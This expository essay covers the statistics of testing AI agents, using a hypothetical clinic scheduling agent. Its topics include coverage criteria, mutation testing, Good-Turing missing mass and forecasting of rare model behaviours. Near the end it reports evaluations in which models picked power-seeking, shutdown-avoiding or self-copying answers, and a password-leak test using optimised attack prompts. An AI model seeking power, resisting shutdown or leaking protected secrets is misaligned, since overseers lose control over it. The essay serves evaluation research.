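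Testers can partition all possible inputs into classes, expecting the system to treat the inputs within each class alike. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with an invoice program that takes 5 percent off orders above £200, 20 percent off orders above £1,000, and a further 10 percent off when a customer buys more than thirty units of product X. Three price bands and two quantity bands make six classes. Testers try orders inside each class, and also orders on its borders and just beyond them, because programmers often put a border in the wrong place.

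In a moral scenario, a border is the point where the right action changes. A tester could vary Ms Okafor's symptom from a sore toe to chest pain, or her next available appointment from an hour later to Thursday, and see where the agent stops moving her appointment. Twenty scenarios like these seem more useful than 20 clear emergencies. But Zhu and colleagues point out that "just off a border" is hard to define for inputs that aren't numbers, and people may disagree about where a moral border lies.

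### Pairs, triples and a failure that needs four factors

Combinatorial criteria start from a table of factors like the clinic's and specify how many of the factors the tests must combine. Cohen, Dalal and colleagues (1997), in *The AETG System*, describe software that generates test sets covering all valid pairs, triples or larger combinations of values. Restricting coverage to valid combinations satisfies the applicability axiom, since tests could never cover 100 percent of a list that included impossible ones.

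For the clinic agent, the arithmetic is as follows.

| What the tests must include | Items on the list | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| every single value | 18 | 4 |
| a normal case, and each change of one factor from it | 13 | 13 |
| every pair of values | 133 | 16 |
| every triple | 516 | at least 48 |
| every combination of four values | 1,108 | at least 144 |
| every combination of all six | 576 | 576 |

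Any two factors contribute as many pairs of values as the product of their numbers of values, so party and conflict contribute 4 × 4 and party and severity contribute 4 × 3. Adding these products over all 15 pairs of factors gives 133 pairs of values. Few tests are needed because each scenario covers 15 of the 133 at once. The minimum is 16, since party and conflict alone form 16 pairs and a scenario can contain only one of them. A standard design called an orthogonal array covers every pair in 16 tests. For triples, the same reasoning applied to the three largest factors gives a minimum of 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 tests.

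Covering pairs instead of full combinations saves more tests as the number of factors grows. If the developers added age, consent and a dozen other omitted factors to reach 20 factors with four values each, there would be about 1.1 trillion full combinations, but covering all the pairs would still take only a few dozen tests. Developers can therefore add missing factors to their list without adding many tests.

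But suppose the agent wrongly gives up an appointment only when another patient loses out, fairness conflicts with the clinic's interest, management gives the order, and the text doesn't point out the unfairness. If any of these four conditions changes, for example if a relative makes the request instead, the agent acts well. Severity and reversibility make no difference, so it fails in 3 × 2 = 6 of the 576 scenarios, including Ms Okafor's.

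Without those six, the remaining 570 scenarios still contain every pair and every triple, because a triple leaves at least one of the four critical factors free to take a harmless value. A test set can therefore satisfy both criteria and still miss the failure. The four factors have 4 × 4 × 3 × 2 = 96 combinations, so a set of 16 tests leaves at least 80 untried, and a set of 48 leaves at least 48.

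NIST cites a fatal crash of a car in autonomous mode that involved four factors: a white truck, a brightly lit sky, the truck's height and its angle to the car. NIST reports that all or nearly all failures involve at most six factors, and concludes that testing combinations of five to seven factors can give high assurance. This guidance is useful when engineers can list the relevant factors, but almost any phrase in a moral scenario might be a factor. The clinic's six-way combinations already make up its whole table, and none of them includes a teenager.

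A test set that covers all triples also covers all pairs, so the triples criterion is stricter, and engineers say that it subsumes the pairs criterion. Zhu and colleagues report a proof by Phyllis Frankl and Weyuker that a stricter criterion doesn't always find more faults. Zhu later found that this depends on how testers use the criterion. If a generator produces scenarios without regard to the criterion and stops once they satisfy it, the stricter criterion gives a better chance of finding a fault, partly because it requires more tests. There is no such guarantee if the generator writes scenarios specifically to fill the list, as many makers of moral test sets do.

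### Planted faults

Mutation testing judges a test set by the faults it catches. The tester makes many slightly altered copies of a program, called mutants, and runs the tests on each. The score is

mutation score = D ÷ (M − E)

where M is the number of mutants, D the number that the tests distinguish from the original, and E the number that behave exactly like the original on all inputs.

For the clinic, developers could create mutants by altering the agent's instructions or training. One mutant might always obey management, and another might ignore anyone outside the conversation. Suppose they make 20 mutants, two of which never behave differently from the original. If the tests expose 12 of the other 18, the score is 12 ÷ 18, or 67 percent. Because a language model may act differently on two runs of the same scenario, the developers would need repeated runs to tell the effect of a mutation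 from ordinary variation.

An older technique, error seeding, uses planted faults to estimate the number of real ones. If the clinic's tests expose two thirds of the planted faults and find six real ones, the estimate is 6 ÷ (2/3) = 9 real faults in total. Zhu and colleagues warn that planted faults are usually much easier to find than real ones, so nine is probably too low.

Mutation testing also assumes that the original program is nearly correct and that tests able to catch simple faults will usually catch complex ones. Neither assumption is safe for a trained model, because nobody wrote its faults into code. Mutation testing may still be the most useful criterion to borrow, because it can expose a gap in the list of factors. If all 576 scenarios involved only adults, a mutant that reports every teenager's appointment to the parents would pass them all. Its survival would alert the developers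 to the gap, but somebody would first have to think of that mutant.

### The uniformity hypothesis

Every partition of scenarios into classes relies on the uniformity hypothesis, which is the assumption that the agent acts acceptably in either all of the scenarios in a class or none of them.

Software engineers also use a related assumption, the regularity hypothesis, that a program is correct on all inputs if it is correct on every input up to some level of complexity. Applied to agents, it would mean that an agent that behaves well in every conversation of up to, say, ten messages also behaves well in longer ones. Zhu and colleagues note that nobody can prove the hypothesis in general or determine the level of complexity at which it is safe to stop testing.

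Hamlet and Taylor (1990), in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, explain why uniform classes are hard to obtain. A tester could put two inputs in the same class when the specification requires the same output for both and the program gives the same output for both. One passing test per class would then prove the program correct. But to draw up those classes, the tester must already know where the program fails, which is what the tests were meant to discover. If the classes are imperfect, one class can contain both inputs that pass and inputs that fail, so a passing test proves nothing about the other inputs in its class.

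After a failure, testers can always blame the definition of the class. If an unfamiliar symptom caused the failure, they can add a factor for how well known the symptom is, but the next failure may require another factor. A class can't be strictly uniform for a language-model agent anyway, because the same scenario can turn out well on one run and badly on the next. Testers can hope at most for a similar failure rate throughout the class. Some moral philosophers also doubt that shared features make cases alike.

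### Partitions against random sampling

If classes are not uniform, testers might do as well by ignoring them and drawing scenarios at random. Joe Duran and Simeon Ntafos compared the two approaches in 1984. Let θ be the probability that the agent fails in a scenario drawn at random from the whole domain, and θᵢ its failure rate in class i. With n tests in total and nᵢ of them in class i, the probability of finding at least one failure is

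- random sampling: 1 − (1 − θ)ⁿ
- partition testing: 1 − the product of (1 − θᵢ)^nᵢ over all the classes.

If the clinic agent always fails in six of the 576 combinations, and all combinations are equally likely, one test per combination is certain to find a failure, while 576 scenarios drawn at random have a 99.8 percent chance of finding one. With only one bad combination, the chance for random sampling falls to 63 percent, which gives the partition a clear advantage. Most of that advantage disappears if the agent doesn't fail in every scenario within a bad combination. For example, if it fails in only a tenth of the possible scenarios within each of six bad combinations, the chance of finding a failure is 47 percent for the partition and 45 percent for random sampling.

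In simulations, Duran and Ntafos found little difference between random testing and partition testing, which surprised many people. Hamlet and Taylor varied the number of classes, the failure rates and the number of tests per class, and random testing was always at least 80 percent as effective as partition testing. In one case, 32 random tests did as well as one test in each of 25 classes. Making the classes more uniform helped only a little. Partition testing had a real advantage only when testers put extra tests where failures were more likely.

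Weyuker and Jeng (1991) showed mathematically, in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, that partitions help when they gather the failures into a few classes and can do much worse than random sampling when they don't. Chen, Tse and Yu (2001) showed in *Proportional sampling strategy* that if each class receives tests in proportion to its size, partition testing is never less likely than random sampling to find a failure, wherever the failures are. No other allocation guarantees this for every program.

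Suppose that 90 percent of the clinic's possible scenarios are routine and 10 percent are dangerous, and the developers can run 100 tests. The table shows the chance of finding at least one failure.

| Where the agent fails | 50 tests in each class | 90 routine, 10 dangerous | 100 at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of routine scenarios | 64% | 84% | 84% |
| 2% of dangerous scenarios | 64% | 18% | 18% |

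Using equal quotas, as moral test sets commonly do, therefore means guessing where the failures are. Equal quotas may still be sensible when some failures do far more damage than others. Zhu and colleagues report a result by Markos Tsoukalas and others on how to estimate the damage from failures when the tests have found none. The best allocation gives each class tests in proportion to its probability multiplied by the damage a failure there would do. For this clinic, equal quotas would be right if a dangerous failure did nine times as much damage as a routine one (0.9 × 1 = 0.1 × 9).

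*A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998), from Bell Labs, defends the usefulness of partitions and argues that some earlier conclusions about their inefficiency were wrong. The theory also doesn't settle how partitions perform on real programs with real faults, which has to be determined by experiment.

Hamlet and Taylor's own criticism is mainly about how much confidence passing partition tests can justify. They accept that partitions are essential in development and are the only way to test for rare catastrophes. But once developers have fixed every fault a set of tests was designed to find, passing those tests again is little evidence of how the software will perform in everyday use. The same would apply if a clinic retrained its agent until it passed all 576 scenarios.

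### The oracle is part of the criterion

All these criteria describe test inputs, and most research on them assumed that someone could judge the results. Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, show that changing the oracle, the means of judging results, can reverse the ranking of two criteria.

In one example, a program should output, at each step, the number it received at the step before, but it mistakenly doubles the number when storing it. One criterion requires all 100 possible one-step tests, and the other requires a single two-step test. The wrong number takes two steps to reach the output, so an oracle that checks only outputs never catches the fault in the one-step tests but has a 99 percent chance of catching it in the two-step test. If the oracle also checks the stored number, the one-step tests do slightly better than the two-step test, because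 they are certain to reveal the fault, while the two-step test has a 99.99 percent chance.

The clinic's developers face a similar choice. An oracle that checks only the agent's replies may pass a polite message to the practice manager and miss that the agent has moved Ms Okafor to next week. It might detect the mistake in a longer scenario, when she writes back in distress. An oracle that also checks the calendar would catch it at once. Staats and colleagues therefore propose defining adequacy for the tests and the oracle together. By that standard, "576 of 576 combinations" is incomplete unless the developers also report what information the oracle had access to and how it determined whether the agent passed.

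## What a sample of scenarios says about unseen ones

A coverage figure describes only the scenarios that developers ran. They can draw conclusions about other scenarios only if they know how the tested ones relate to them, and the best-understood case is random sampling. If the tests are independent random draws from the situations an agent will meet, developers can use a run of passes to estimate an upper limit on how often the agent fails. They can also use the kinds of situation in the sample to estimate how much is still unseen.

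### The rule of three

Let p be the share of situations in which the clinic agent fails, and suppose its developers test it on n situations drawn at random. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the luckier a clean record would be. By convention, statisticians rule out any p that would make a clean record less than 5 percent likely, so the limit is the value that satisfies

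(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n independent tests produce no failures, the rule of three puts the failure rate below about 3/n at 95 percent confidence. At 99 percent confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n. A single failure among the n tests raises the 95 percent limit to about 4.7/n.

If the agent handles 576 randomly drawn messages without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence limit on its failure rate is 0.52 percent. At that rate, a clinic that receives 200 such messages a day could still see about one failure a day. The grid of 576 combinations would not support even this claim, because the developers chose one scenario per combination rather than drawing messages at random from the inbox.

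For cars, n becomes very large. In the University of York blog post *Are we nearly there yet?* (2020), Simon Burton of the engineering company Bosch considers a developer who wants to show that an automated car travels 3.85 million km between collisions on average, a figure based on German crash statistics. At 95 percent confidence, this takes 11.6 million km without a collision, about three times the target. One collision would raise the requirement to about 18 million km. Burton adds that any change to the driving function means starting again.

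Tests count towards n only if they are independent. The 400 items by Fränken and colleagues, for example, come from 50 stories in eight versions each. If a model passed all 400, the rule would give a limit of 0.75 percent. But if the model tends to pass or fail all versions of a story together, the evidence is closer to that from 50 tests, and the limit is closer to 6 percent. Running one scenario many times doesn't increase n either, since it only measures how reliably the agent handles that scenario.

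### Collecting scenario types

The same arithmetic applies to kinds of situation. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) asked when engineers can stop recording traffic in search of new scenario types, such as a lane change or another car cutting in. They treated this as a coupon collector's problem, in which each type is like a sticker and the task is to work out how many stickers someone must buy to complete a set when some are rarer than others.

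Their method starts by counting how often each known type occurs in the recordings. The engineers then add an imaginary undiscovered type, choose a probability for it, and scale the other probabilities down so that the total is still 1. A computer draws types at random until every type has appeared, including the imaginary one, and repeats this many times. S is the number of draws that was enough in, say, 95 percent of the repetitions. If the real collection is larger than S and no new type has appeared, the engineers can stop collecting.

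Hauer and colleagues tried this on four mixes of known types. Three were invented, and the fourth, the early city mix, was based on American driving data. The table gives S at 95 percent.

| Known types | New type has probability 0.001 | 0.0001 | 0.00001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway, early (15 types) | 2,991 | 29,966 | 332,544 |
| Motorway, later (45 types) | 3,001 | 30,312 | 333,595 |
| City, early (6 types) | 3,063 | 29,988 | 299,330 |
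| City, later (30 types) | 46,007 | 47,876 | 299,600 |

The figures near 3,000 are the rule of three again. In the first three mixes, every known type is more common than 0.001 and very unlikely to be still missing after 3,000 draws, so the result depends almost entirely on the wait for the new type. The chance of missing it in n draws is 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent at 2,995 draws, and the rule gives 3/0.001 = 3,000. The number of known types makes hardly any difference. (The motorway figures in the last column are about a tenth higher than this reasoning gives, possibly because of some quirk in the simulation.)

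The later city mix needs 46,007 draws because the simulated collector must also find 15 types with probabilities between 0.0001 and 0.0005. Five types at 0.0001 alone would explain this number. Each would have about a 1 percent chance of not appearing in 46,000 draws, so the chance of missing at least one would be about 5 percent.

Even in this city, 3,000 independent draws leave only a 5 percent chance of missing a particular type with probability 0.001. The criterion also requires waiting for types that the engineers already know. If a type has occurred once in R samples, its estimated probability is 1/R, and by the rule of three it takes about 3R samples to be 95 percent sure of seeing it again. So a collection can't satisfy the criterion while it contains a type that has occurred only once or twice. This extra requirement is useful because a sample with many such rare types has probably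 missed others like them.

The guarantee covers only types at least as common as the imaginary one, and Hauer and colleagues admit that its probability is hard to choose in advance. They also assume that samples are independent, and warn that more recording in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal scenarios that occur in the mountains. A clinic's sample of a thousand messages from one week of flu season would have the same weakness.

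### The missing mass

A developer may care less about any single missing type than about all of them together. A hundred unseen types with a probability of 0.0001 each would make up 1 percent of all situations, although each is too rare to trouble a threshold of 0.001. This total is the missing mass. The statistician I. J. Good published a simple estimate of it in 1953, now known as the Good-Turing estimate:

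missing mass ≈ (categories seen exactly once) ÷ (sample size)

The share of messages in the sample whose category appears exactly once is a good guide to how often the next message will belong to an unseen category. This is because, if each message were set aside in turn and compared with the rest, only these messages would belong to a category that the rest did not contain.

Suppose the clinic's developers draw 2,000 messages at random, sort them by the moral situation they raise, and find 60 categories with only one message each. The estimated missing mass, meaning the share of all messages that raise situations absent from the sample, is 60 ÷ 2,000, or 3 percent. At 200 messages a day, that would be about six messages a day.

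This estimate can be quite uncertain. A guarantee by David McAllester and Luis Ortiz, which *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates, limits the error at 95 percent confidence to

1/n + 2.42 × √(ln 80 ÷ n)

For 2,000 messages the margin is 11 percentage points, so with an estimate of 3 percent, the guarantee rules out only a missing mass above about 14 percent. Reducing the margin to one point would take about 260,000 messages. The formula has to hold for every possible mix of categories, so the actual error is usually much smaller than the margin, but 3 percent is still an estimate, not an upper limit.

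The result also depends on how finely the developers divide messages into categories. The missing mass approaches 100 percent if they treat every wording as a new category, since nearly every message is unique, and it is zero if they use two broad categories. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) describes a mild case of dividing too finely, in which software that groups texts by their form puts paraphrases in separate categories and inflates the number of categories seen once. Developers also choose how many examples of a category are enough. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to categories that have occurred fewer times than a chosen minimum, which suits a developer who would not trust a single example.

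### When the sample comes from a generator

A fuzzer tests software by feeding it large numbers of automatically generated inputs, and it can run indefinitely. In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) wrote that testers mostly relied on experience and guesswork to decide when to stop a fuzzer, and proposed the Good-Turing estimate as a better guide. Böhme compared testing to counting species in a rainforest. Each input is an animal, and its species is the path it takes through the program and whether it causes a crash.

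In Böhme's example, a fuzzer called AFL tested an image-reading library. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had occurred exactly once, which gives a missing mass of 447 ÷ 63.6 million, or about 7 in a million. After 24 hours it had fallen to 0.8 in a million. No input had crashed the library, so a first crash would count as a new species, and the missing mass is therefore also an estimated upper limit on the chance that the next input causes a crash.

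Estimating how many categories remain is harder. A common formula, Chao1, estimates the number of unseen categories as about f₁²/(2f₂), where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of categories seen once and twice. For the image library, this implied a total of about 6,400 paths after 12 hours and 5,200 after 24. AFL had found 5,392 by the end of a week, more than the 24-hour estimate. The clinic's developers would do better to report the share of situations they have probably missed than the number of categories.

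The computer scientist John Rushby objected in 1992 that nobody can extrapolate from software tests. Engineers can test a bridge at a few points because its behaviour changes smoothly between them, but software can behave quite differently on two similar inputs. Böhme (2018), in *Assurance in Software Testing*, replies that these estimators do not assume smoothness. That is right, since they rely on how the testers drew the sample, but it also means that their estimates hold only for the source of that sample. Böhme notes in *STADS* that every statistical claim about AFL applies only to the inputs AFL can generate.

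The same is true of a language model that writes moral scenarios. Suppose a model writes 20,000 scenarios for the clinic agent and just ten categories occur only once. The estimated missing mass is 0.05 percent, so buying more scenarios from the same model and prompt would mostly waste money. But the scenarios may cover much less than 99.95 percent of what happens at the clinic. If the model never writes about a teenager who wants to hide an appointment from her parents, that situation adds nothing to the estimate, however often it arises there.

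If a generator sees its earlier scenarios and tries not to repeat them, its draws are no longer independent. It produces fewer repeats, so more categories occur only once and the estimate of the missing mass is too high. AFL also chooses inputs based on earlier ones, and Böhme found that the estimates still became more accurate as testing went on, but this would need to be checked for a language model.

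Once the developers have real messages, they can measure directly how much the generator misses. If they draw 2,000 messages at random and 140 belong to categories the generator never produced, it missed about 7 percent of the clinic's situations, give or take a percentage point.

### Deciding when to stop

The error limit above holds for a sample size chosen in advance. In practice, developers look at the results after every batch and stop when they are satisfied, which makes them more likely to be misled by chance. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that limits the probability that the next session will contain a kind of failure not yet seen, and that remains valid however often developers look.

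The method works like a series of bets. To test whether this probability is below 5 percent, a gambler starts with one dollar. In the simplest version, each session without a new kind of failure multiplies the money by 1.05, and each session with one multiplies it by 0.05. While the true probability is 5 percent or more, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5 percent. Reaching 20 dollars is therefore good evidence that the probability has fallen below 5 percent. This takes 62 sessions if no new kinds of failure appear, compared with about 60 under the rule of three, so being able to check at any time adds only about two sessions in this case. However, a single new kind of failure loses 95 percent of the money, so Li and colleagues divide the money among bets of many sizes and starting times.

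The researchers tried the method on records of real coding agents. A language model judged which of about 5,000 sessions contained failures and described those failures, and the researchers grouped the descriptions into 538 kinds. They then sampled sessions from this collection, so they knew the true probability at every step. The probability started near 15 percent and fell slowly. On average, it took 3,045 sessions for the method to establish that the probability was below 10 percent.

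Even after 3,000 sessions of ordinary coding, nearly one in ten further sessions might show a new kind of failure. This rate is high partly because the failures were sorted into narrow kinds. At most 1,033 sessions had failed, and many kinds contained only one or two failures. Still, a moral test set with a few hundred scenarios is unlikely to reveal most of the ways an agent can go wrong.

Judging that many sessions takes a lot of work. When Li and colleagues let an automatic judge label most of them and checked a random share against trusted labels, the number of trusted labels needed fell to 896, but the number of sessions needed rose to 8,943. Their method also gives a rude reply and a fatal delay equal weight as new kinds of failure. They point out that no sampling method can put an upper limit on expected harm if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

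### Forecasting rare behaviour

A failure count gives little information when it is zero. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) observes that even OpenAI's simulations of deployment become imprecise when the behaviour is rare enough. But a language model's output is partly random, so an agent that has passed a scenario once may still fail it on another run, and evaluators can measure that risk.

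*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Anthropic, uses this to forecast risks in deployment. It defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that the model's response to it shows a given behaviour. Testers can estimate this probability by running the query many times, or calculate it directly if the behaviour is producing a specific piece of text. The researchers convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and take the ten highest scores in the test set. They then plot the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed each score, fit a straight line, and extend it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, gives reasons to expect such a line for many distributions.

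On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the logarithm of the worst probability by the same factor. Suppose that one clinic scenario in 100 has at least a 0.1 percent chance of making the agent give away a patient's appointment, and one in 1,000 has at least a 1 percent chance. The base-10 logarithm then shrinks by a third, from −3 to −2. Reducing it by a third of its current size for each further tenfold increase gives the forecasts below.

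| Scenarios | Chance of failure in the worst one | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | tests |
| 1,000 | 1% | tests |
| 10,000 | 4.6% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 13% | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on model-written requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with 72 percent across a wider range of settings. The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, against 72 percent for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. These results are impressive for events that had not yet happened, but an error of a factor of ten either way is still large. If the forecast is one failure in a hundred runs, the worst scenario might fail once in ten runs or once in a thousand.

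A second experiment is closer to moral testing. The researchers gave a model 100,000 sets of standing instructions, for jobs in areas such as sales and medicine, and asked multiple-choice questions in which one answer meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Their forecasts of the highest probability of a bad answer were off by 5 percentage points on average. Developers most need a forecast for questions where no instructions in the test set made the bad answer the more likely one, and on those questions the average error was 14 points.

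All of this assumes that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues say that adaptive attackers and new uses may break this assumption. They also checked forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude in the number of queries, while a popular model answers billions.

The method's forecasts can be too low even when the distributions match. In a follow-up study, *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) applied the method to real chatbot prompts marked as toxic and scored each prompt by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast of the highest score was too low for all eleven models they tried. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was too low by a factor of about 60.

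A rare kind of input can cause such errors. In one of their experiments, a model had to protect a password, and 0.32 percent of the prompts were optimised attacks. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while a deployment set of 891 usually contained at least one. When the test set contained no attacks, the line described only the ordinary prompts. If a thousand clinic scenarios happened to include no teenager, the forecast would have the same defect, and fitting the line more closely to the adult cases would not fix it.

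To fix this, Schwarzer and Niekum train the model until its worst failures follow the line. In the password experiment, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks far less likely. But without a safeguard, training improved the forecast while raising the highest leak probability from about 11 percent to over 50 percent, so a model may still be dangerous even when its failures are predictable.

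*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports better results, with reliable forecasts for harmful requests based on 309 requests with 25 paraphrases each. But the researchers split the paraphrases at random between test and deployment, so nearly every request would have had versions in both sets. The experiment is therefore good evidence about new wordings but provides little evidence about new kinds of request.

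Measuring the individual probabilities more accurately would also help, because the line depends on only ten of them. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, save effort by repeatedly shifting their samples towards partial outputs that seem likely to lead to the rare event. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) suggests using such estimates in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. That would make the ten points more accurate, but they would still come from the kinds of scenario in the test set.

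### Very low failure rates

Two papers from 1993 explain why testing can't show that the most dangerous systems meet the failure rates engineers demand of them. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a flight system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its average time to failure is about 10 billion hours, or more than a million years. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait 114 years on average for the first failure, and they would need more than one failure for a good estimate.

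Extrapolating from repairs does not make it practical to demonstrate very high reliability. Butler and Finelli extended the trend in data from a program whose failure rate fell each time its developers removed a bug. On that trend, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for its most demanding level of safety, even though it states that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

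Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly but that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million years of testing become 16 months. The clinic agent is closer to such a system than to a flight computer. If the clinic will tolerate at most one disastrous act in ten years, at 200 messages a day, that is one in 730,000 messages, and the rule of three requires about 2.2 million tests without a disaster. Many copies of the agent could run these tests in parallel.

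Someone still has to judge the results, which Butler and Finelli warn often takes longer than running the test. At one minute each, 2.2 million judgments would take one person about 20 working years. The clinic would also need 30 years to receive that many messages. Most of the tests would therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as other clinics or a generator, and the bound given by the rule of three would apply to that source.

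Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, say that test results can predict reliability in use only if the tests represent the conditions of use. They add that engineers don't know how to calculate reliability in one setting from reliability in another. They also found diminishing returns from repairs. After 40 failures in one military system, total testing time was 22 times the average time between failures it had reached. After 130 failures, it was 70 times. Testing finds frequent faults first, so later faults take longer to find and fixing them improves the system less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

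A repair can also introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini see no way to be confident in a repaired system except to run it for a long time without failure. If the clinic's supplier updates the language model twice a year, the developers would have to repeat the 2.2 million tests each time, or find some other reason to believe the agent still behaves as it did.

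## When test scenarios and deployment differ in distribution

Statistical limits such as the rule of three apply only to the distribution the sample was drawn from. How well limits calculated from generated scenarios apply to patients' messages depends on the distribution shift between the two, which can take three forms.

The mix of situations can differ between testing and deployment, which statisticians call covariate shift. For example, nine out of ten test scenarios might state the moral feature outright, while seven out of ten real messages leave the agent to notice it.

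The right response to the same situation can also change. For example, a father might ask for his fifteen-year-old's appointment times. The agent should answer under last year's privacy policy but refuse under this year's, even though the message is identical. In lecture notes, Tian (2024) calls this posterior drift.

Deployment can also bring situations that the test set never contained, such as the teenager who wants to hide an appointment from her parents. Weighting cannot correct this extreme change in the mix.

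### Reweighting the test results

As before, suppose the clinic agent fails in 2 percent of situations that state the moral feature and in 20 percent of those that don't.

| | Feature stated | Feature must be noticed | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 2% | 20% | |
| Share of tests | 90% | 10% | 3.8% |
| Share of deployment | 30% | 70% | 14.6% |
| Weight | 1/3 | 7 | |

Developers who know both mixes can correct the 3.8 percent by importance weighting, which gives each test the weight

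weight = (probability of the situation in deployment) ÷ (probability of the situation in the test set)

The ratio is 0.3 ÷ 0.9 = 1/3 for stated features and 0.7 ÷ 0.1 = 7 for unstated ones. In 1,000 tests, the developers would expect 18 failures among the 900 stated cases and 20 among the 100 unstated ones. The weighted total is 18 × 1/3 + 20 × 7 = 146 failures per 1,000, or 14.6 percent. *Sampling Bias Compensation for Robust Evaluation of Audio Classification Systems* (2026) applies the same ratio to sound recordings when only an unrepresentative subset is labeled.

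The corrected figure is less precise than 1,000 tests would suggest, because it depends mostly on the 100 unstated cases. A common measure of the loss is Kish's effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² ÷ (sum of the squared weights) = 1,000² ÷ 5,000 = 200

The 1,000 tests therefore give an estimate about as precise as 200 random draws from the inbox would. An exact calculation gives about 160 draws, because the heavily weighted cases also have the most variable results. The 95 percent margin of error is ±5.5 percentage points, compared with ±2.2 for 1,000 random messages. Adding 400 scenarios with unstated features would reduce the 5.5-point margin to about 2.5.

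The clinic's loss is large compared with the typical loss in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026), which reweights results to compare language models fairly. In 120 comparisons, the median effective sample size was 90 percent of the actual sample size, though the lowest was 14 percent.

Weighting test results to match deployment requires two assumptions, both built into the formula for deployment-weighted scores in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026). Every kind of situation that occurs in deployment must have some chance of appearing in the test set, and results within each kind must follow the same pattern in testing and deployment.

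If the test set contains no cases with unstated features, the first assumption fails and the weight would be 0.7 ÷ 0. The measured failure rate would be 2 percent, but the true rate could be anything from 0.6 percent, if the agent never fails in the missing cases, to 70.6 percent, if it always does. The effective sample size would not reveal the problem, because the remaining tests are all of one kind and get equal weights, so 1,000 tests still count as 1,000.

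The second assumption can fail without anyone noticing. An "unstated" test scenario might contain one obvious clue, while a real message might put that clue after three paragraphs about parking. Both count as unstated, so the weighting applies the test's 20 percent failure rate to both.

### Features that models have to find

The difference between 2 and 20 percent is invented, but Kilov, Hendy and colleagues found a related difference in real models in *Discerning What Matters* (2025). They collected answers to 12 published moral vignettes from six language models and from members of the public, then had 590 people judge the answers in pairs. No model did significantly worse than the public on any of five skills. GPT-4o had an estimated chance of about 58 percent of beating the human answer at picking out the morally relevant features.

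The researchers then repeated the study with 12 new scenarios that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant details. GPT-4o lost its advantage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's chance of beating the human answer on the same skill fell from about 53 to 41 percent, and two other models also did significantly worse than the public. Once the models had identified the features, they were about as good as people at explaining why those features mattered.

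The new scenarios also differed from the old ones in that no model could have seen them in training, which may explain part of the fall. The models are also old by now. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, eight more recent models named much the same moral features when irrelevant details of a case changed. This is encouraging, but a model can also consistently miss the same feature. The clinic's developers would do best to measure the two failure rates themselves, using irrelevant material from real messages.

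### A bound on the failure rate in use

A more general theory applies when nobody can sort situations into a few kinds with known proportions. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, studied programs that learn from examples in one setting and then work in another. Their results concern yes-or-no decisions, such as whether the agent should alert a human. Let h be the agent's decision rule. Their simplest bound is

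failure in deployment ≤ failure in tests + d₁ + difference in the right answers

Here d₁ is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that tests and deployment give to the same set of situations. The last term is the average difference between the right answers in the two settings, computed over either test situations or deployment situations, whichever gives the smaller average.

For the clinic, the largest difference is 60 percentage points, since unstated features make up 10 percent of tests and 70 percent of messages. If the right answers are the same, the bound on the failure rate is 3.8 + 120 = 123.8 percent, which is useless because a failure rate can't exceed 100 percent. The actual rate was 14.6 percent. The bound is so loose because it allows for an agent that fails in exactly the situations that become more common.

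Ben-David and colleagues therefore derived another bound that considers only the differences that could matter to the kind of rule in question:

ε_dep(h) ≤ ε_test(h) + ½ d(test, deployment) + λ

- ε_dep(h) and ε_test(h) are the rule's failure rates in deployment and in tests.
- d is twice the largest change, between tests and deployment, in how often any two rules of the same class disagree.
- λ is the combined failure rate, in tests plus deployment, of the single rule that does best on both together.

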